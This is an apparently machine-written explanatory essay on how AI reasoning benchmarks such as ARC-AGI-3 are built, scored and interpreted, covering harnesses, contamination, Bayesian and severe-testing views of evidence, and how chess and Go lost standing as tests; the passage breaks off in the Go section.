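# Which tests of AI reasoning would impress researchers, and how benchmarks lose prestige once AI passes them

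## What tests of machine reasoning are and why researchers argue about them

A test of machine reasoning is a set of problems meant to show whether a computer system reaches conclusions by combining information in steps, rather than by recalling answers or following surface cues. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a machine had to pass for a person in typed conversation, and researchers have since proposed chess, school mathematics, visual puzzles and unsolved mathematical problems. Machines have passed many of these tests, but researchers have often disagreed about what passing showed, and some tests that once looked decisive now count for little. Some people attribute this to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

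In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Eight months later, on 17 November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score depended on a special test setup.

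By then, researchers had been arguing over such scores for two months. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra almost reached the maximum score in September, François Chollet, who designed the test, brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In a sceptical first reaction, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said that the key question, how robust the capability was, remained open.

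### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, quotes a simple task from a 2019 Google DeepMind collection: find the probability of getting q, q and l, in that order, when drawing three letters without replacement from a jumble of twelve. A program can mark the answer, 1/110, automatically, which is much of the reason AI researchers like to test systems on mathematics. In ARC-AGI-3, each task is a game with several levels, played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most seven kinds of action and must find out by experiment what they do and what counts as winning.

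A test's scoring rule involves choices that aren't visible in the final score. For the older ARC puzzles, in which the solver produces a single grid of colours, an answer earns credit only if every cell is right. ARC-AGI-3 also rewards efficiency. For each level that a system finishes, the scorer divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A low total can therefore come from a system that failed to finish levels or from one that finished them inefficiently, and the total alone doesn't show which.

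The human baseline is the number of actions a person needed, so it depends on which person is chosen. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation had ten members of the public try each game once, with the same limited information as the AI. For each level, the foundation used the median action count among the people who finished it. It kept a game only if at least two people had completed all of it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical tester completed them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an estimate of 48% for the average tester on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in that comparison, but it based the estimate on the foundation's own gameplay logs.

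Some benchmarks also have a public and a private part. The public tasks show developers the format, and the private ones guard against contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a system's training data. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses half of the hidden games for its competition, and hardly anyone outside the foundation has access to them. It uses the other half to test commercial models, which run on their makers' computers, so it has to send the games there. The foundation requires the companies to retain none of this data but acknowledges that some may still leak over time, so it calls these games "semi-private".

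### Running a model through a test

Most systems tested today are large language models. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and work through problems. The tester usually has to turn the task into text. A coloured grid, for example, becomes rows of digits, with one digit per colour. For a static puzzle, the model then receives the examples and the question and produces an answer grid, which a program compares with the solution.

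Even this conversion can change whether a model scores above or below people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 480 simple grid puzzles, both as text and as pictures. At its medium reasoning setting, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text but only 5.6% as pictures. The people in the comparison, who saw pictures, solved 73%.

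In a game test, the testing program sends the model the current board as text, with a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and sends the new board. This repeats until the model has finished the level or taken five times as many actions as a human. The software around the model during a test, called the harness, determines how the model acts, what it can keep in memory between moves, and which tools it has, such as the ability to run code. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from move to move. ARC Prize publishes both figures because they measure different things. The plainer harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, while the other shows how well a model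 does with the memory features its maker built for it.

Testers also assume, though they rarely say so, that a model's output is an attempt to answer the question. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, cited here as *Position* (2025), disputes this for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A wrong answer from a base model may be a failure to reason, or it may be a plausible continuation of text in which someone gets a sum wrong.

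### Two meanings of "reasoning"

The same paper defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from existing information. Most researchers would accept that definition, I suspect because it leaves open whether to look at the conclusions or at how they are drawn.

Researchers who judge reasoning by its conclusions think a system reasons if it reliably solves unfamiliar problems, whatever happens inside it. The ARC Prize Foundation takes a similar approach, defining general intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

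Others use "reasoning" to mean a certain kind of inner process, so they don't count a right answer reached in the wrong way. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of a person who sees smoke and infers fire, knowing that fire causes smoke. A language model given the word "smoke", by contrast, often produces "fire" because the two words frequently appear together in its training data. Bender (2026), a linguist writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that benchmark scores cannot support talk of "reasoning" at all without a theory of how the system produces its answers. This standard is demanding, since people credit one another with reasoning every day without such a theory, but a score alone does not show how a system reached its answers.

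One of the puzzles that Beger and colleagues used illustrates the gap. The solver sees a few lines of coloured cells, each paired with a single cell, and has to find the rule. One human participant's rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as numbers, and its rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Both rules fit the examples and led to the correct answer.

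A made-up line of cells shows how the two rules can give different answers. If the cells are 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If they are 5, 2, 8, the middle cell is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The numbers were arbitrary labels for colours, so their numerical order should never have mattered. Claude's rule is a shortcut, a cue or method that yields correct answers without the ability that the test's makers wanted to measure. A system with so many such rules that one always fit would solve new puzzle after new puzzle, and so would reason in the behavioural sense, but it might still have no notion of a middle.

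It is hard to say how closely real models resemble that imaginary one. Beger and colleagues found that the best models' stated rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. A model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, though the rule and the answer grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. The models they tested also date from 2025.

More testing can expose some shortcuts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles of this type with ten test grids each, up from about three in earlier versions. The best openly available model tested got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles, so whether its performance counts as reliable depends on the standard used. Because behaviour alone could not show which abstractions the models had formed, the researchers also examined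 their internal representations. There, the puzzles formed clear groups according to the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, rather than mainly by the ideas they were designed around, such as inside and outside. This is evidence against the view that the models use only a collection of unrelated tricks. It also suggests that a model can have stable abstractions other than the expected ones, so anyone who judges reasoning by its inner process must decide whether that process has to be the same as the human one.

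### What "impressive" can mean

Researchers who call a result impressive may mean that it surprised them, that the task is difficult for people, or that the result is informative about an ability. A result often meets only some of these criteria. A pocket calculator instantly adds −841,880,142.544 and 411,127, which few people could do in their heads, but nobody is surprised or learns anything about reasoning from it.

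Whether a result is surprising depends on what people expected. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that people would still use fewer actions than machines, even on games that machines could finish. Astra then used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprise corrected a belief about machines that well-placed people had held. But a result can also surprise a forecaster only because they were badly informed.

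A task's difficulty for people is probably the least dependable measure of how hard it will be for AI, though it is the most tempting one. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games mostly take a person a few minutes. OpenAI pointed out, with some puzzlement, that the same model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The score was low partly because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Still, ranking the two tasks by human difficulty would have wrongly predicted which one the model would do better on.

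A result is informative if a system without the ability in question would be unlikely to produce it. It needn't be hard or surprising. The line 5, 2, 8 is easy for a child, but it distinguishes between two rules that the original puzzle could not. Conversely, a spectacular result may demonstrate a narrower ability than people suppose. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, because they take one astonishing feat to establish general ability.

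A test can also stop being informative even though its tasks are still just as hard for people. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, four new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on the original ARC puzzles.

### Who has a stake in the verdict

Researchers care because benchmarks influence the direction of their field as well as measure its progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. On a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark, the AI methods of the day did no better than simple statistics, which helped dry up funding. The 2012 ImageNet picture-sorting contest set off the boom in neural networks. Benchmark results can also affect scientific reputations. Marcus, who had argued for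 nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra built such models while playing the games.

Developers use scores as advertising. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Five weeks earlier, unhappy with a score of 7.8%, the company had published its own runs in a different harness, with roughly triple the score on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation behind the test replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both sides had a point, and each defended the setup that suited its purpose.

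Test makers need people to take their tests seriously, and they often depend on the companies whose systems they test. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations from AI laboratories. To address this conflict of interest, its testing policy requires it to disclose donors, deny sponsors access to hidden tasks, and exclude staff with a personal interest in a laboratory from decisions about that laboratory's results. The outside panel that reviews the policy includes Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the study by Beger and colleagues that questions what high scores on such puzzles mean.

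Forecasters make predictions about particular tasks and sometimes bet money on them. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten such tasks at the end of 2024. The public mostly sees test results as a single figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for declaring an "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score, when the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell which harness produced it.

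## When passing a test is evidence of reasoning

A pass is evidence that a system reasons if a reasoning system would be more likely to pass than one that does not reason. The bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if it reasons) / P(pass if it does not)

P stands for probability. The prior odds express what an observer believed before the test, and the posterior odds express what the observer should believe after a pass. A 20% chance, for instance, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio.

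Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system reasons (all the numbers in this example are invented). A system that reasons would pass the test with probability 0.8, and one that doesn't would pass with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a pass raises the odds from 0.25 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. Then someone finds near copies of the questions in the training data. A system that doesn't reason could have passed by recalling answers, so the observer raises the 0.1 to, say, 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.33, and the same pass should raise the observer's estimate from 20% to only 25%.

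A surprising result can also be weak evidence. A reasoning system might pass a much harder test with probability 0.1, and any other system with probability 0.08. The observer should then expect a pass only 8.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.08), compared with 24% for the original, uncontaminated test. A pass would surprise people, but it should raise the observer's probability that the system reasons only from 20% to about 24%. A quiz on very obscure facts might work like this, because few systems of any kind would pass, and those that did would pass mostly because of what happened to be in their training data.

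Under the rule, two observers can agree on the value of a test and still disagree about the system. After the same pass on the uncontaminated test, an observer who started at 2% should end at 14%, and one who started at 50% should end at 89%. But arguments over AI results are often about P(pass if it does not), because nobody has a set of systems known not to reason on which to measure it. Researchers have to think of ways a system could pass without reasoning, and then check whether the system could have used them.

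### Severe tests and valid tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo reaches a similar standard without assigning probabilities to beliefs. Gelman, Haig and Hennig (2019) explain in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* that her 1996 book built on Karl Popper's idea that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. In Mayo's account, a claim has passed a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false.

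Severity in this sense is a property of the whole testing procedure. According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), Mayo measures it by the errors a procedure would make over a hypothetical series of repetitions, and she objects to judging data and hypotheses apart from the experiment that produced the data. By this standard a benchmark score alone is incomplete, because it doesn't show how often the same procedure would give a good score to a system without the ability. In the invented example, the original test fails 90% of the systems that don't reason, and the contaminated version fails only 40%. The very hard test fails 92% of them, but systems that do reason would also fail it nine times out of ten, so a pass barely fits the claim that a system reasons, and the test isn't a severe one.

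Mayo also recommends testing small, local claims first and working up to larger theories. The claim that a system reasons is too broad for one experiment to refute. A narrower claim, such as that the system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying things, is much easier to refute.

To infer reasoning from a test score, a researcher needs a test with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics and has it multiply 1,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. A pocket calculator would get full marks. The same test would be more informative about a schoolchild, because children who can multiply large numbers have usually learned other mathematics too, which needn't be true of machines. Exams designed for doctors or lawyers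 raise the same problem when a language model takes them.

Most AI researchers report benchmark results as though they were the same thing as capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, objects that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at that ability. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a late 2025 talk, she argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because their scores predict real-world performance poorly.

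### What a convincing test has to rule out

Most of the features that researchers want in a test make a system less likely to pass without reasoning. Each feature rules out a particular alternative explanation for a pass.

A model cannot solve a new task by recalling the answer. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models had improved at puzzles from a game that the group keeps secret and that developers had probably not trained them on. Models also rebuilt large programs nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. Both results are hard to explain by recall alone. But a question that nobody has asked before may still closely resemble thousands of old ones. Mitchell uses the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for answering a question by blending the answers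 to similar ones.

A new task can still contain a giveaway, so a test also needs to be free of shortcuts. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that people in Germany hailed in 1904 as the first thinking animal. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was away, and an official study found the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. A horse that could read faces but couldn't count would almost always pass with ordinary questioners, but almost always fail when the questioner didn't know the answer. A pass under the second condition would therefore have been strong evidence of counting.

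Defining success in advance prevents anyone from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results. A developer with several models, harnesses and scoring methods can often find some combination that looks good. Researchers in other fields deal with this by preregistering their studies, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. The 2024 paper on preregistration argues that preregistration does not make a test's severity any clearer if the researchers may deviate from the plan. A benchmark whose owner adjusts the rules after the first results has the same weakness.

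Unreported attempts can make passing a good test weak evidence of reasoning. Suppose a developer runs the original test from the invented example ten times and announces only that the system passed. If the attempts are independent, a system that doesn't reason has a 65% chance of passing at least once. A system that reasons is almost certain to, so the announcement should raise the observer's belief from 20% to just 28%. Cost also matters, because an expensive run may have involved a search through a huge number of candidate answers. Mitchell notes that when an early version of OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC puzzles in 2024, the estimated cost was close to $5,000 per puzzle. A high cost doesn't show that a system failed to reason, since people also spend longer on hard problems, but without knowing the cost, nobody can judge how much of the success came from search.

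If a result depends on the wording of the question, the system may have responded to the wording instead of the problem. Science News describes a study of 11 language models in which reordering the answers on a multiple-choice benchmark could affect their performance. Beger and colleagues found another kind of instability when they ran their models three times on 48 grid puzzles. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a model's explanation fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The categories were the intended rule, a different rule that also fits the examples, and a wrong rule. A model's average accuracy can therefore stay steady while the way it arrives at its answers varies considerably.

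Inspecting a model's work helps to rule out lucky guesses and correct answers reached for bad reasons. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could run code, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. For people the figure was about 7%, but the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers, so the true gap may be larger or smaller. Inspection is more conclusive when the work is itself the answer, as with a mathematical proof, because a model may not have used the rule it states. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it, though even a valid proof may closely follow an argument in the training data.

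Passing several different kinds of test is evidence that developers didn't train a system narrowly for one of them. When two tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two passes with a ratio of 8 each would raise the observer's confidence that the system is reasoning from 20% to 94%. But benchmarks are rarely independent. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, suggests that twenty benchmarks showing the same trend may amount to about three data points. With a likelihood ratio of 2 per test, twenty independent passes would multiply the odds by about a million, while three would multiply them by 8.

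AI models' scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. Companies may be collecting training data for each subject separately, in which case there is no deeper reason for the pattern. Or the models may have an underlying general capability, comparable to IQ in people. Passing one test would be a good reason to expect success on unrelated tasks only if the second explanation is right.

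### Why a failed test can mislead

A fair comparison between AI and people requires both to face the same or equivalent difficulties. Otherwise, their scores may differ because the tests differ. This matters even more when interpreting failures than when interpreting passes.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) urged AI researchers to adopt it. Babies, for example, seem to expect objects to fall, because in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Yet they drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, which may be because they can't yet control their hands.

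The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This was much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak, because the researchers had ruled out the most obvious other explanation.

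Bayes' rule also applies to failures. In the invented example, failing the original test should lower the observer's belief from 20% to about 5%. If a confusing answer format would make even a system that can reason fail 70% of the time, a failure should lower the belief only to about 16%.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer, each based on experiments with image-recognition programs:

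- Give the machine human limitations. Researchers can fool such programs by altering a picture in ways that people don't notice, which looks like proof that machines see very differently from us. When one team made the programs view pictures through a simulated retina, the alterations needed to turn a "cat" into a "dog" made the cat look more like a dog to people as well.
- Give people the machine's limitations. Some programs confidently label meaningless patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle, but these programs have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
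- Use different materials for each. People recognize objects in small fragments of a picture until the fragments shrink below a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Machines declined gradually on the same fragments, but they showed the sudden drop too when researchers selected the fragments to suit machines.

At least one difference remained. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they judged whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone found nothing unfair in the test that could explain this, and so took it as a sign of a real difference between people and the networks of that time.

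Language models can fail tests of abilities they have, for reasons particular to how they work. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English. The models tended to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, which shows they were sensitive to the grammar, but they were often less accurate when asked the question directly. A limit on computation can also hide an ability. The same model may fail a problem when it has to answer immediately and solve it when it can write out intermediate steps, much as a student may need pen and paper.

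It isn't always obvious which difficulties are irrelevant. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models' scores fell far more than people's. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which models of that time did badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it.

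Someone defending a model can blame any failure on some obstacle, so the excuse needs evidence of its own. Beger and colleagues provide some. When o3 was given the grid puzzles as pictures and could run code, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy therefore understated o3's grasp of the rules on the picture versions, whereas it had overstated it on the text versions.

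### Unfair standards for people and machines

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) thinks that researchers also misjudge the human side of the comparison. He calls it "anthropofabulation" when people judge other creatures or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Critics often say, for instance, that neural networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 160,000 human games and then on over 100 million games against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that people learn from many more examples than we commonly assume. He adds that human decisions are often opaque too, and that people also chase rewards instead of solving the problem. These arguments weaken some supposed contrasts between people and neural networks, but as he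 acknowledges, they don't establish that the networks are intelligent.

In one unfair comparison, people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Millière and Rathkopf say this is part of a wider pattern. Psychologists studying people infer ability from success and inability from failure, but researchers studying language models infer only inability from failure. Millière and Rathkopf think this bias grew out of a reasonable fear of treating machines as human.

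Psychologists who study animals and infants can't assume that their subjects have human-like understanding, and several researchers have proposed borrowing their methods to test AI. Voudouris and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for adult humans can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate machines. Mitchell's talk offered researchers six principles: to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, design controls for alternative explanations, vary the questions, investigate how the system works, separate competence from performance, and study errors and negative results.

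Her main example is a long dispute about babies. In 2007 a team reported that infants who had watched a puppet show nearly always reached for the puppet that had helped another one up a hill rather than the one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When it bounced in the hindering scene instead, infants preferred the hinderer, and when it bounced in both, they split evenly. The first team's lead author answered in 2015 with new experiments suggesting that the second team's version had made the climber's goal unclear. A replication by 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

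Mitchell wants AI researchers to challenge one another's explanations in this way, and complains that AI conferences dismiss such work as "incremental". She doesn't dwell on a practical obstacle, which is that AI systems change quickly. The argument about infants took 17 years, whereas AI systems mastered ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of its release. A slow exchange of papers would mostly yield conclusions about obsolete models, so test makers would need to build many of the controls into a benchmark before releasing it.

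### Block's lookup table

All of this relies mainly on behaviour, and some philosophers doubt that behaviour can ever show whether a system thinks. Block makes the best-known argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he rejects the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines a machine built for a one-hour typed conversation. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After each further reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster",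 because the programmers thought of all its clever remarks.

Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant until people learn his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He grants that Martians with a psychology very different from ours could be intelligent, and excludes only certain processes, such as playing back other people's answers.

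One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that it would need about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, also argues that no memorizing machine could pass a Turing test. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. He can be right about the definition without weakening the test as evidence. The lookup machine would certainly pass, but the chance that a real system is such a machine is practically zero, so the possibility adds almost nothing to the probability that a system would pass without reasoning.

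That defence works for open-ended conversation, but it fails for a fixed benchmark. A table of answers to 1,000 published questions fits easily on a phone, and a model that has memorized a contaminated test is in effect a small version of Block's machine. Block also suggests a design that needs less storage, combining a modest number of stored conversations with conversational tricks. A 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist had already fooled people in short exchanges with tricks alone. The size of the universe doesn't rule out such a hybrid, so testers need a steady supply of unfamiliar tasks to do so.

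Another reply changes the definition of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, so one could require a system to respond sensibly without such a search. Block points out that this concedes his argument, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He is right, but a tester can still gather evidence about that inner process from the outside by recording how much memory and computation the system uses.

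In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the example doesn't separate intelligence from behaviour.

Researchers can also examine how a system works internally, at least if it is small. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network learned a general method for adding, but the answers it had memorized interfered with that method until further training removed them. Until then, it had both memorized answers and a modest form of reasoning, and its test scores understated its ability. Its method doesn't have to resemble a person's to count as addition. Millière and Rathkopf call the view that it does "mechanistic chauvinism", and argue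 that what matters is whether the method works generally.

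## How chess, conversation and pronoun puzzles lost their standing as tests

### Chess

Whether a machine's method matters became a practical question in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. For forty years AI researchers had treated chess as a serious test of thought. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Nobody can follow every line of play to its end, so a strong player apparently had to know which few moves were worth considering.

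In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and a temperament of its own. It might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled finding this far-fetched even at the time.

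Deep Blue won mainly by search, examining about 200 million positions per second. Such a program lists the legal moves in a position, about 35 on average, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on for several moves. It scores the positions it reaches with a fairly simple formula. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gives the usual values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, with adjustments for where the pieces stand and how safe the king is. The program then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies well. If its queen could take a pawn but a rook would then take the queen, the program would gain 1 and lose 9, so it would reject the capture without needing any concept of a blunder.

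Deep Blue couldn't discuss poetry. After an earlier version lost a match to Kasparov in February 1996, Davis pointed out that it couldn't even answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. After Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, he told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought", and said he now realized it didn't. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he compared playing chess without thinking to flying without flapping one's wings. He had a good reason to revise his view, though some people would call it a textbook case of the AI effect. His forecast had implied that a program without general intelligence had almost no chance of beating everyone at chess. Deep Blue lacked general intelligence and was getting close, so the chance was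 evidently much higher than he had thought, which made winning at chess much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He called the machine a "little bit" intelligent and agreed that it was too narrow to count as intelligent in the full sense, but he rejected the popular argument that "blind" search cannot be intelligence. Any real explanation of intelligence, he argued, will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, like the operations of a single brain cell. A grandmaster may unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 remembered ones, and people call the result insight because they can't see the checking.

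The philosopher John Searle said Deep Blue mattered no more than a pocket calculator, because human intelligence requires consciousness. By that standard, no chess result could have counted as evidence of intelligence. Kasparov was more impressed. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice from the 1996 match as "a wonderful and extremely human move".

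In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, objected to what the field had given up to win at chess. He recalled that a Russian mathematician had called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple subject for studying general principles. Chess programmers, he said, had behaved like geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing. Early programs had discarded unpromising moves, as people do, and one Soviet program had avoided moves that resembled known mistakes. Later programmers dropped both methods because examining every move on fast hardware worked better. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, so McCarthy thought they would play almost as well on a board stretched to 8 by 32 squares as on a normal one. He thought the programs of 1997 would be unable to search such a board deeply.

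Simon saw more of human thought in Deep Blue than McCarthy did. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he admitted that he hadn't expected brute force to matter so much. But he said in 1996 that he would call what Deep Blue did "thinking", because it recognized useless lines of play and discarded them. He and McCarthy disagreed partly about whether it did this, and McCarthy later added a footnote saying he had heard that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.

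To repair the test, McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers would again have to find clever ways to choose what to examine. Other critics of Deep Blue turned to a different game.

### Go

Go attracted researchers because the kind of search that had succeeded at chess looked hopeless there. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to enclose territory, and each turn offers an average of about 200 possible moves. Four moves ahead, there are about 1.5 million possible positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The New York Times estimated that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to search as deeply as chess programs did, even if it skipped most of the possibilities.

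Such a machine would also have had trouble judging the positions it reached. Go has no king, and all the stones are alike, so programmers had no simple formula for working out who was ahead. Experts look at a group of stones and sense whether it is "alive", meaning that the opponent cannot capture it. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, had put about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas into it, and he called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go. The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans. The newspaper said a machine victory would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

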